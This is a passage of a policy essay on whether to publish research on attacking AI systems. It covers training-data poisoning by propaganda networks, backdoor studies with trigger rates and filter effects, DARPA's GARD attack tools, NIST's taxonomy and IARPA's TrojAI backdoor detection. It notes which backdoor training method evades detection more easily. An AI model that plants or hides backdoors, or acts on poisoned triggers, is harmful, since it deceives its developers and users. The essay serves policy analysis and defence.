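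None of the accounts of the network links it to published attack papers. Its stories go back to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale training data was practical. Reposting state media on 150 sites takes money and some web design, but no knowledge of attack research. NewsGuard concluded that influencing chatbots was the network's main goal, partly because it publishes so much and attracts so few human readers. That is suggestive, but an operation paid by the number of articles it publishes would look much the same. Even if the network did start targeting chatbots at some point, it was already public knowledge that they draw on the web.

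More recently, researchers have been learning from propaganda campaigns. Graf and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that propaganda can poison pretraining data, and Hu and colleagues cite them for the finding that such content can get into realistic pipelines for collecting web text. A state that already publishes millions of articles a year might therefore find it easier to plant a backdoor than a newcomer would. But it would have to stop relying on mass reposting, as the network does, because developers commonly remove duplicates from training text. The network's 3.6 million reposts are largely duplicates, whereas Hu and colleagues deliberately varied the subject and style of every poisoned document.

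### Corrupting what a system reads in a crisis

A model is trained months or years before it is used, but a decision-support system also reads new data every hour. In *The Data Is the Target*, a Lawfare article, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a military strategy. An extract published under the same title in Homeland Security Newswire explains that these systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces are tempted to combine their own sensors and intelligence with commercial and public sources. But an opponent may be able to falsify any source they add, and AI makes it easy to forge documents and create synthetic pictures.

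Their example is a Chinese commercial ship that the US military nearly boarded during the war with Iran. CNN broke the story on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *US military AI blunder*, an analyst for US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which commanders treated like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

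None of the accounts mentions an attacker. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the conclusion as a chatbot hallucination and adds that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors. Bresnick and Probasco also present the case as an example of the risk of mixing sources, and do not claim that anyone had tampered with them. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. The case is therefore weak evidence about data poisoning, though it is stronger evidence about how far a false report can spread once it has the right format.

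A deliberate forgery might have been harder to stop. Officials caught this error because the chatbot had misread the cargo, which a second look could reveal. If a rival had falsified the manifest, the chatbot could have summarised it accurately, and an official checking its report against the manifest would have found no discrepancy. Only independent information about the ship, such as a photograph of it being loaded, would have exposed the forgery. But the forger would have needed to know that somebody was looking at that ship and which public records the chatbot would consult.

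The forger would not have needed a paper on machine learning, because a false manifest also deceives an analyst working without AI. Published research becomes relevant if he wants a model to trust his document over ten others, but that attack is closer to prompt injection than to anything Souly or Hu and their colleagues tested. AI does make forgery more dangerous, because it may combine a forged document with secret intelligence in a single paragraph, and a reader who sees only that paragraph can't tell which part came from the public web.

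### Checking where data come from, and what a model does

Hu and colleagues suggest two places to stop a backdoor, one of which is the data. A developer can prefer trusted sources, give anonymous web text less weight and screen for poison. The researchers doubt that screening will be enough, because the more effective of their two kinds of document was hard to filter. It stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine repair. They conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison.

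Their own results are somewhat more encouraging. A filter that caught 90 per cent of poisoned documents would cut 500,000 to 50,000. With the rare trigger, that cut reduced the largest model's rate over 32 tries from 20 per cent in a comparable run to 0.8 per cent. To get 500,000 past the filter, the attacker would have to produce five million documents and get them collected. But a smaller model trained on 40 billion tokens still reached 20.8 per cent with 50,000 documents, so that ratio is unreliable. Against the gibberish attack, a filter that caught 60 per cent would leave 100 of the 250 documents, which was too few to work in Souly and colleagues' tests, but an attacker could restore the 250 by writing a few hundred more.

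Propaganda networks are easier to filter because a filter can use a list of their sites. But the list will always lag behind new addresses, and it won't catch the same text copied onto a respectable site.

Hu and colleagues think it more practical to watch what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue the harmful command. Without anyone having to find the poison, software can run the agent in a sealed environment with few permissions, allow only listed commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These defenses work much better against harmful actions than against slanted answers, since a summary that leaves out a ship contains no forbidden command.

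Official guidance addresses many of the same issues. In 2025 CISA and partner agencies in the US and abroad issued an information sheet on AI data security. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends that developers, as they collect data, check where the data came from and who has handled them, and that they run quality controls. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for secure and resilient AI in national security and for agencies to share information on threats. The government also funds work on detecting backdoors. For decision-support systems, IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends purchasing standards for reliability and ease of monitoring, and training for operators and commanders.

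Provenance checks suit training data better than live data. A developer can leave out a web page whose origin it can't establish and lose almost nothing, whereas an analyst following a ship may have only one source. A digital signature can prove that a manifest came from the shipping company and hasn't been altered since, but not that the company told the truth. For live data, a simpler and possibly more useful measure is software that marks each statement in a report with its source and labels the parts a model wrote.

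## How much of this knowledge does China already produce itself?

A government that persuades its researchers to keep an attack secret gains little if its rival already knows the attack or can read about it in someone else's paper. The best public evidence on this comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET that counts research articles by the countries where their authors work. The table shows its figures for English-language articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024.

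| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth | Citations per article | Articles among the most cited | Share of the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | +105% | 25.9 | 1,084 | 32% |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 43.3 | 854 | 26% |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | +395% | 11.7 | 181 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | +23% | 35.0 | 218 | 7% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | +89% | 39.8 | 201 | 6% |

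ETO's *Documentation* defines "most cited" as the top 10 per cent of each year's articles. The numbers fit this definition, since China's 1,084 most-cited articles are 32 per cent of about 3,400, and 3,400 is roughly a tenth of the field's 33,000 or so articles.

If the growth figures compare 2019 with 2024 and the change was fairly steady, China and the United States each published about 1,000 articles in 2019. By 2024 China was publishing about 2,000 a year and the United States slightly fewer than in 2019. Nine of the ten most prolific institutions are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University, and the tenth is in Singapore. The leading companies are more evenly split. Microsoft leads with 140 articles, followed by Tencent with 128 and Alibaba with 125.

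### If every American article disappeared

These figures are the basis for an argument that secrecy would be futile. Without the 6,064 articles that have an American author, about 27,000 would remain, or 82 per cent of the field, including 74 per cent of the most cited articles. If Britain, Australia, South Korea, Germany, Canada and Japan also stopped publishing, at least 64 per cent of all articles would still appear. A real policy would withhold far fewer articles. Withholding one American article in twenty would shrink the field by less than 1 per cent.

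Joint work between American and Chinese researchers makes secrecy even harder. ETO counts an article by researchers in both countries once for each country, so some of the 6,064 American articles also have Chinese authors, who would know the results even if nobody published them.

The argument also applies to rivals who publish little. Russia is not among ETO's ten leading countries, so it has fewer articles than tenth-placed Singapore, which has 641. But Russian researchers can read Chinese articles as easily as American ones, so they would be cut off from this research only if China also stopped publishing.

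But a few articles may matter far more than the rest. The 854 most cited American articles received about three quarters of all citations to American work in the field. Without the most cited articles from both countries, American articles average 13 citations and Chinese ones 12, so the American lead in citations comes almost entirely from several hundred articles. If those contain the methods that everyone else builds on, withholding 300 well-chosen papers could have a much larger effect than the figure of 1 per cent implies.

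This objection is weaker than it looks. Chinese output has grown so fast that American articles are older on average, and so have had more time to collect citations. China leads ETO's list of the most cited articles, which corrects for this by comparing articles from the same year. A government would have to pick out the important papers before publication, when nobody has cited them. Citations also show how much other researchers use a paper, which may have little to do with whether it would help an army fool a drone.

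### What the count misses

ETO warns against using its figures to judge which country is "ahead", and says that sorting articles into fields requires judgement, so its counts are estimates. Some articles also lack information about where their authors work, so a few of the 27,000 that would supposedly remain may be American.

The larger omissions make China's own knowledge look smaller than it is. ETO covers only articles with English titles or abstracts, partly because Chinese policies have made it difficult to get data on publications in Chinese. This matters most for research by the armed forces. CSET researchers counted AI papers by authors in the Chinese military and police from 2010 to 2019, and found 51,602 of them, or 93 per cent, only in a Chinese database (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021, *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*). An English-language count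 would probably miss these papers.

ETO cannot count secret research in any country. Secret Chinese research strengthens the futility argument, while secret American research doesn't affect the argument because a rival can't read that research.

### Does the argument hold for jailbreaks and interpretability?

ETO does not count jailbreak papers separately, so China's share of them could be higher or lower than its 27 per cent share of adversarial machine learning research. ETO's figures also end in 2024, when the jailbreak literature was still young. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports over 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024. That literature grew by 886 per cent over the period, so most of the articles are recent.

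Hackers also don't always use what their country's researchers know. Google found that hostile users of Gemini, some of them backed by states, tried basic jailbreaks taken from public prompts. If Chinese hackers were among them, the thousands of articles from Chinese universities had not made their methods any more sophisticated. Such users may get more help from a prompt they can copy from a website than from a research paper written in their own country.

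The nearest comparable figures for interpretability cover AI safety as a whole, of which interpretability is probably a large part. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and found interpretability to be the largest kind of safety research. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the total, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, or 12 per cent. About four fifths of safety articles would therefore also remain if those with American authors were removed.

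The most cited work looks very different. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024) gives the figures for safety, and ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives those for AI as a whole.

| Field | Most cited articles with American authors | With Chinese authors | Left without the American ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 26% | 32% | 74% |
| AI as a whole | 36% | 31% | 64% |
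| AI safety | 58% | 20% | 42% |

If interpretability resembles safety research in general, withholding American work would remove more than half of the most influential articles. An older study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), covers interpretability and robustness, which is research on making models resist errors and attacks. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the United States also published the most in both of these areas, while Chinese researchers were increasingly interested in robustness. Chinese researchers may therefore have put more effort into robustness, which helps with evasion, than into interpretability, which explains a model's internals.

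The American lead is shrinking. Chinese output on AI safety grew by 365 per cent from 2019 to 2024, while American output grew by 66 per cent. On the same assumption of steady growth, Chinese output rose from roughly 400 articles a year to nearly 2,000, and American output from about 1,500 to 2,500.

Article counts also don't reflect who has access to a model's internals, which interpretability research requires. Nobody in China can examine the internals of a closed model such as Claude without stealing its weights. If Anthropic keeps a finding about Claude's internals to itself, no Chinese team can publish the same finding a few months later, so the futility argument fails for such findings.

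Chinese researchers can more easily produce new methods for themselves than findings about a particular closed model. They can test a new way of finding patterns in a model on any open model, and Chinese companies release some of the most widely used ones. But withholding a finding about a closed model's internals would protect little, unless a rival could use it to write an input that subverts the model, or could steal the model.

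### How close are the publishers to China's security services?

Some of the Chinese universities that publish most on attacking machine learning have had ties to state hacking groups, which security researchers call APTs. The Record's *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research* summarises a CSET study of six universities with such ties. Three of the six are on ETO's list of the ten most prolific institutions: Zhejiang University with 341 articles, Shanghai Jiao Tong with 285 and Xidian with 227. Together, the three account for up to a tenth of the Chinese total.

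Xidian has offered a graduate programme with an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, that managed one of the hacking groups. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong have published with members of a military hacking unit. Zhejiang is the most relevant of the three, because its researchers study how to poison training data and plant backdoors, as well as how to defend against such attacks, and the armed forces have recruited many hackers there. Nobody has tied the university itself to a particular campaign.

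Dakota Cary, who wrote the CSET study, argues that these partnerships let hackers move research quickly "from the lab to the field". That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. A professor who works for the intelligence service may never meet the team at the same large university that publishes on backdoors. Most of Shanghai Jiao Tong's work on AI and security, for instance, uses AI to detect malicious web addresses, botnets and intruders. At the Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the six, only two of 51 AI papers were about cyber security. CSET's researchers suspect that Harbin, which may work on top-secret projects, does more and doesn't publish it.

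Universities can also work for the armed forces openly, through contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most military AI contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to defence. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that train engineers for the defence industry, also win such contracts. A CSET supplement to the count by Murdick and colleagues found that since 2018 these universities have published slightly more AI research in mainly English-language venues than in Chinese ones, so some defence-linked work appears in ETO's figures. But CSET found no AI papers outside the Chinese database from 2010 to 2020 for two military bodies that lead on AI, the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department.

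Murdick and colleagues assigned 5,503 of the military and police papers to computer vision, the largest specific field, and only 383 to human language. So, at least before ChatGPT, the armed forces had far more experience with the models that evasion attacks target than with language models. The count doesn't separate papers on attacking image recognition from papers on improving it.

### What Chinese officers write and what they buy

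Chinese military writers know about these attacks, but they mostly write about them as a danger to their own systems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. A third were by authors at the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies, and most of the others were by academics and defence-industry engineers.

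Several of these writers warn that adversarial examples can deceive neural networks, and that an enemy could contaminate training data or tamper with algorithms. Others complain that nobody can explain why the models reach their answers, or that camouflage and electro-optical decoys can fool Chinese sensors. Because China has not fought a war in more than four decades, some worry that its models learn from exercises that differ too much from real combat. They also note that enemy deception makes battlefield data hard to label correctly.

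Someone can know that an attack exists without being able to carry it out against an American drone. But even in 2022, these writers would have learned nothing new from an article that only introduced the general idea of evasion or poisoning. Bresnick cautions that the writers may not know the PLA's latest work and may censor themselves, so their worries could exaggerate or understate the problem.

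Procurement records show more directly what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for decision-support systems that collect material from the web, software that combines data from many sensors to find ships and submarines, and better recognition of people in camouflage. It also asked for tools to interfere with satellite communications and systems that make deepfakes.

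Probasco and colleagues describe no PLA request for a way to attack an opponent's AI models. This is somewhat surprising because the PLA was open about other offensive projects, including some in space and cyberspace. But the researchers had no access to classified documents, didn't set out to count such requests, and left most requests about robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies. The PLA may also develop such attacks in its own institutes, and the exercise at Zhurihe showed that it trains to deceive AI with ordinary decoys. The records are therefore slight evidence that the PLA was not buying model attacks from commercial suppliers, and almost no evidence about its ability to carry them out.

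The requests do show how the PLA could use a published attack. Many gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver, on small budgets, which suggests the PLA was trying out many ideas to see which worked. A supplier who found a promising attack in a paper could probably have a prototype ready within half a year, though not one tested against the real target.

### What a delay would be worth

The strongest reply to the futility argument is that delay is valuable even if China would eventually discover most attacks without American help. For example, a country that learned how to blind a targeting system a month after a war ended could not use the method in that war. CSET's *Academics, AI, and APTs*, the study of the six universities, makes a similar point about cyber operations, where an advantage "even if only for a moment" can bring lasting gains.

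How long might the delay be? Suppose that research groups around the world need 12 months on average to find a certain weakness, and that each country's chance of finding it first equals its share of the articles. The American share is 18 per cent. Working without the Americans, the others would need

12 / 0.82 = 14.6 months

on average. Across all weaknesses, then, American secrecy would delay a rival by less than three months, which seems to confirm that it is futile.

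But keeping a weakness secret can delay others only if Americans found it first. If the others' chance of finding it is the same every month, they need another 14.6 months on average after Americans find it and keep quiet. The average delay across all weaknesses is short because Americans find only 18 per cent of them first, but any paper the government considers withholding describes one of those. If Americans found 58 per cent first, which is their share of the most cited safety research, the delay for such a paper would be 12 / 0.42, or about 29 months.

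The 12-month figure is invented, and several assumptions make the delay look longer than it would probably be. Research groups often pursue the same problem at the same time, so someone else may be only weeks behind. Researchers discuss their results at conferences and seminars long before they publish. A rival's intelligence service could also steal an unpublished finding, and any spy who learned that the government had withheld it would know it was worth stealing.

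The delay also helps only if defenders use it. They might retrain a detector, add a second kind of sensor or stop relying on a system in a crisis. RAND's researchers think many weaknesses come from the way models learn, and a year may not be enough to repair one of those. Commanders who know about such a weakness could still have analysts check the images in which the software found nothing, which depends more on having enough staff than on having more time.

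## Why has the US government released attack tools and taxonomies to everyone?

Keeping an attack secret gives defenders time, but it also prevents most of them from testing their own systems against it. Since 2019, American defence and intelligence agencies have mostly preferred openness. They have paid researchers to turn published attacks into working software and have put that software online, along with collections of deliberately sabotaged models.

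### Why a defence programme needed attacks

The policy took shape in DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*. DARPA thought attacks were advancing faster than defences. Researchers kept finding ways around each new defence, and most defences worked only against the attack they were designed for. GARD was to spend four years developing defences against whole classes of attack, and one contractor was to build a testbed where every defence faced the same attacks.

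A programme that only wanted defences still needed good attack software, because a defence's score depends on the attack it faces. DARPA's main measure was

(M − P) / (N − P)

N is a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P is its accuracy under attack without a defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The result is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. A companion measure replaces N with B, the accuracy under attack with an existing standard defence, so a result above 1 means the new defence is better than the standard one. The table applies both measures to one imaginary defence. DARPA set the goals for image models in the programme's middle phase.

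| | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack (N) | 90 | 90 |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence (P) | 10 | 70 |
| Accuracy under attack, standard defence (B) | 42 | 77 |
| Accuracy under attack, new defence (M) | 58 | 86 |
| Share of the loss won back (goal: above 0.7) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gain relative to the standard defence (goal: above 2) | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The defence meets both goals against the weak attack but neither against the strong one. Researchers who write the attacks that test their own defences have little reason to make them strong. A shared library of attacks takes that choice away, and DARPA asked for one from the start, in a testbed that other organisations could use.

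DARPA also doubted that a developer could protect a model just by keeping it secret. Its call drew attention to "blind" attacks, which get around secrecy because the attacker prepares them without querying the target.

DARPA released the tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). The Armory testbed runs defences against known attacks under conditions that other researchers can repeat. It draws heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library for evading, poisoning and copying models, and for working out what data they were trained on. The APRICOT dataset lets researchers test defences against physical patches that fool object detectors. Google Research contributed a set of defences known to be broken, so newcomers could practise finding out why they fail.

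Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared the release with cryptography, where researchers had found that if they were "open to letting people take a run at things, the technology will improve". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, he also said he wanted to "get the knowledge out so developers can build systems that are defended", whether for the armed forces, other agencies or private companies. Commercial developers can't test their products with tools restricted to people with security clearances. The core of the release was also already public, because IBM had published the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox before GARD paid for improvements to it.

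### What a toolbox saves each side

As GARD was ending, DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office behind the programme, said that open tools would "raise defenses broadly" and that the Pentagon could adapt them to its own needs.

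The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office uses these tools in the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a software suite for testing military AI. JATIC includes IBM's HEART, a selection of attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for people who test models for the Pentagon. HEART sorts attacks by the kind of change they make, whether someone could carry them out on a physical object, and whether they need white-box access. It also has an interface for testers who write little code.

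Such a suite saves a defender far more work than it saves an attacker. Suppose the Pentagon wants to try 20 attacks on 40 models. Fitting each attack to each model separately takes 800 jobs. If all the attacks and models follow the same rules for exchanging data, as JATIC's tools are meant to, an engineer fits each one once, which takes 60 jobs. A rival who wants to try five attacks on one model has five jobs without the common rules and six with them, so the rules save him no work.

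The toolbox does save a rival the time it takes to turn a paper into working code. If that is two weeks for each attack, it saves the rival ten weeks and the Pentagon's testers 40. Having to spend ten weeks of one engineer's time might deter a small group of activists, but hardly an intelligence service, so releasing the code helps weak attackers more than rival states. The toolbox also doesn't contain the target model or a good surrogate for it, and these are usually harder to get than the code.

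A standard test has one drawback that grows with the rival's skill. HEART's documentation is public, so a rival can see which kinds of attack military testers have available and develop one that isn't among them. It can also practise against the published defences. Testers can reduce this drawback by adding their own private attacks.

### Two public catalogues

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and took part in GARD, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. It began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and other companies. ATLAS sorts attackers' methods by stage of attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and includes case studies from real incidents and researchers' tests. MITRE took the format from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of hacking methods, so security teams that know ATT&CK can add AI to their routine checks. ATLAS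 entries describe what attackers do, which is of far less practical help to an attacker than Armory's code.

NIST published its taxonomy on 4 January 2024 and a revised edition on 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology's Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats*. Staff of Cisco and the British government's AI Security Institute helped write the revised edition. Vassilev and colleagues drew on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. They wrote for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and they wanted to establish a common language for later standards. Each class of attack has a code, so a purchasing officer can demand tests against NISTAML.015 (prompt injection through material the model reads) and the supplier will know what that covers.

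The taxonomy mainly saves a rival state reading time. The passages on the limits of widely used defences are probably the most sensitive, because a rival could use them to infer which attacks are likely to succeed. But buyers need the same passages to judge suppliers' claims.

### TrojAI's sabotaged models

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented its TrojAI programme to possible contractors two weeks after DARPA's call. TrojAI was meant to find backdoors in finished models before anyone deploys them. IARPA's *TrojAI* page describes a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

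Testing a detector requires models known to contain backdoors, and nobody has a collection of those from real espionage, so NIST made its own. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020) describes the first round, in which the models recognised invented traffic signs and half of them contained a backdoor. NIST gave everyone one set of models to practise on, ran the submitted detectors on a hidden set, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

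*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that IARPA wanted to use talent from around the world because attackers keep innovating. It admits that the research community took part less than IARPA had hoped, although researchers in many countries used the datasets. The programme also benefited from openness itself, since it could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023.

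The contestants found two main ways to detect a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare them with, but it becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It did better on larger models but needs much more computing power. Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis" because the number of possible triggers in text is too large to search. They also say that nobody can yet be certain of removing a known backdoor without damaging the model.

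This is candid for an intelligence agency. A rival who reads it learns that planting a backdoor in a language model may be worth the effort, even if he learns nothing about how to do it, but Pentagon officials also learn not to trust a supplier who claims to have cleaned a suspect model.

TrojAI also shows how interpretability can help a defender. Its researchers fed language models texts that set off a backdoor and texts that didn't, and computed a direction from them in the same way as the one for a friendly tone. They then used the direction to detect whether a new text set off the backdoor. At the best layer of each model, the detector had on average a 93.5% chance of giving a higher score to a text that set off the backdoor than to one that didn't, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

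The result is less useful to a buyer than it sounds, because computing the direction requires texts that set off the backdoor, and a buyer doesn't know the triggers as the researchers did. The score also depended heavily on how the backdoor had been trained into the model, averaging 0.998 for one method and 0.865 for another. Someone planting a backdoor can use these scores to choose the method that is harder to detect, so the defensive finding helps attackers too.

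Another TrojAI experiment tested whether detectors could find backdoors that work only occasionally, like the weak ones Hu and colleagues produced with a rare trigger. Question-answering models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of backdoor reliability to qualify for the contest. The researchers ran the contestants' detectors on models that had not qualified, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4. They expected the detectors to struggle, but the median loss on the detection scale was less than 0.05. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* now offers rejected models like these to the public, with a warning that some may be badly trained.

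### What stayed closed

GARD's openness had limits from the beginning. DARPA allowed contractors to use only published attacks and barred them from developing new ones. It also excluded attacks on military or other government systems and any extension to military datasets. Test scenarios could not copy any system in operation. Armory therefore contains no secret methods and reveals nothing about how a particular drone or targeting system fails.

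The call set no general limit on publication. It treated GARD as fundamental research, which a long-standing presidential directive defines as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. DARPA required contractors to get permission before publishing anything only if their project was highly likely to reveal how well a military system performs, or a manufacturing technology unique and critical to defence. Foreign organisations could apply, subject to export controls and security rules.

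TrojAI withheld its test models because contestants who could inspect them might have found the backdoors by hand, and the programme wanted software that could find them without human help. NIST published the first round's holdout models in August 2020, so at least some were withheld only temporarily.

The clearest hesitation was over Armory. Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy*, which the developers submitted to JATIC's leadership, explains that in 2023 they kept the JATIC version on a closed server because the chief digital and AI office had not yet decided how the project should handle open source. The original version stayed public. The developers proposed making the JATIC version public by the end of the year. They had already put a provisional copy on the main public index of Python software for the convenience of other contractors, so outsiders could install it before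 the policy was settled. The developers planned to keep only the project's internal planning notes on the closed server, so nothing suggests that anyone had judged the code too dangerous to release.

The government has published general methods but kept back the results of applying them to its own equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentioned that a related programme would address the armed forces more specifically, but did not name it. SABER fits the description, and its participants need clearances and DARPA's approval to publish.

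### How much weight the officials' judgement deserves

These releases are good evidence that officials with access to secret intelligence expected openness to do more good than harm. Researchers who defend publication can fairly point out that DARPA and the intelligence agencies did not consider a library of attacks too dangerous to release.

But this argument is limited, because GARD's managers released software for attacks that anyone could already read about. Their choice is weak evidence of whether they would have published a new attack that worked on deployed systems. Publication was also the default for fundamental research, and officials usually scrutinize a decision to follow a default less than a decision to break with one. Agencies that fund research also benefit when outsiders use their tools, while the harm from a successful attack falls on whoever operates the target.

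The decisions are also old. DARPA drafted the GARD call before ChatGPT existed and released Armory a year before ChatGPT's launch. The Pentagon now relies on AI far more, so a rival would gain more from defeating that AI. But officials have had several years to change their minds, and DARPA's *GARD* page still offers all four sets of material to researchers. The Commerce Department updated its entry for the leftover TrojAI models in June 2026.

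None of this proves that the officials were right. That would require knowing how often rivals used the tools and how many weaknesses defenders repaired because of them. Turek calls GARD's defences state of the art, but he is a programme official assessing his own agency's work. Reese and colleagues' admission that outside participation fell short is more informative, because it suggests that at least part of the expected benefit did not occur.

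### Policy since 2025

The White House wants to fund more of this research. Its July 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, has a section on investing in breakthroughs in interpretability and robustness. The reason given, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, is that AI systems are too unpredictable for high-stakes uses in national security. DARPA is to lead the research with the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*. The government therefore treats interpretability as a security need, although that doesn't settle whether the results should be public. A staff member at IAPS, a policy institute, welcomed the plan and asked the government to include security problems that industry neglects.

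Congress has concentrated on the systems the Pentagon uses. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act of 18 December 2025, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI. The policy must cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, tampering with models and attacks on their supply chain. It must also adopt frameworks that the industry recognises, which means companies must be allowed to read them. A report to Congress on the department's current practices was due on 31 August 2026.

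*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write security standards for contractors that protect the AI it acquires against data poisoning, tampering and theft. The strictest standards must resemble the protections for national security systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of the standards against the risk of slowing development. The section covers a system's weights, training data and algorithms, as well as the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. A contractor may therefore have to guard the tests he built for a Pentagon model, even if he built them from a library that is free to download.

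Neither section restricts what researchers may publish. Lawfare counts AI security among the few safety subjects on which Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), section 1533 of the same act required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models, and to finish a department-wide framework for testing them by June 2027. Lawfare suspects that the department may carry this out with less attention to safety than the text implies.

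A House Armed Services Committee draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department. If Congress adopts it, the Pentagon would have a record of how its own AI fails in service, which published research can't supply. It could compare those failures with the ones expected from the published attacks.

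## Does publishing an attack help defenders more than attackers?

American agencies put attack tools online because they expected the tools to help defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that such an expectation depends on. They were concerned with the misuse of AI, such as machine-written fake news, but most of the factors apply just as well to attacks on AI systems.

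Publishing an attack helps attackers little if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from other attackers. It also helps them little if they don't follow the research or lack something else the attack requires. Defenders, too, may already know about the weakness or be unable to act on the paper. How much they gain depends on how many more people start looking for a fix, whether a fix exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who is vulnerable.

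Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. An intelligence service with its own machine-learning laboratory learns little from a routine paper on evasion, and a militia without engineers can't use one. A mid-sized state with good programmers and few researchers gains the most. Who falls in this zone also depends on what the researchers release, since code helps weaker attackers and a new idea helps strong ones.

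Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same result. They want researchers to ask themselves which decision they would like the whole field to make. That works in a community with shared norms, but the US government can't set norms for Chinese universities, which publish more on adversarial machine learning than American ones do. American policy therefore has to take into account what those universities would publish anyway.

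The framework explains why openness works well for ordinary software. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair removes it completely, and computers install the update automatically. Openness works less well for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and its lock, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building. Openness works even less well for nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

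Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason doesn't apply to counter-AI, where the weak point is a model that its owner can retrain or replace. But they also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system", and many attacks on AI seem to exploit weaknesses of that kind.

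### The same factors, attack by attack

| | Evasion | Data poisoning | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a rival find it anyway? | Probably | The method, probably | Very probably, since anyone can test public chatbots | Methods yes, findings about closed models no |
| Can he use it? | With a good surrogate and an object that works outdoors | If developers collect his data, and without being able to check | On public chatbots directly, on closed systems only through what they read | Rarely without the weights |
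| Can defenders use it? | Yes, they have the model and real images | Developers yes, buyers less so | Yes | Yes, they have the weights |
| Is there a fix? | A partial one | Partial: filters and limits on what a model may do | Partial inside the model, better around it | Usually nothing to fix |
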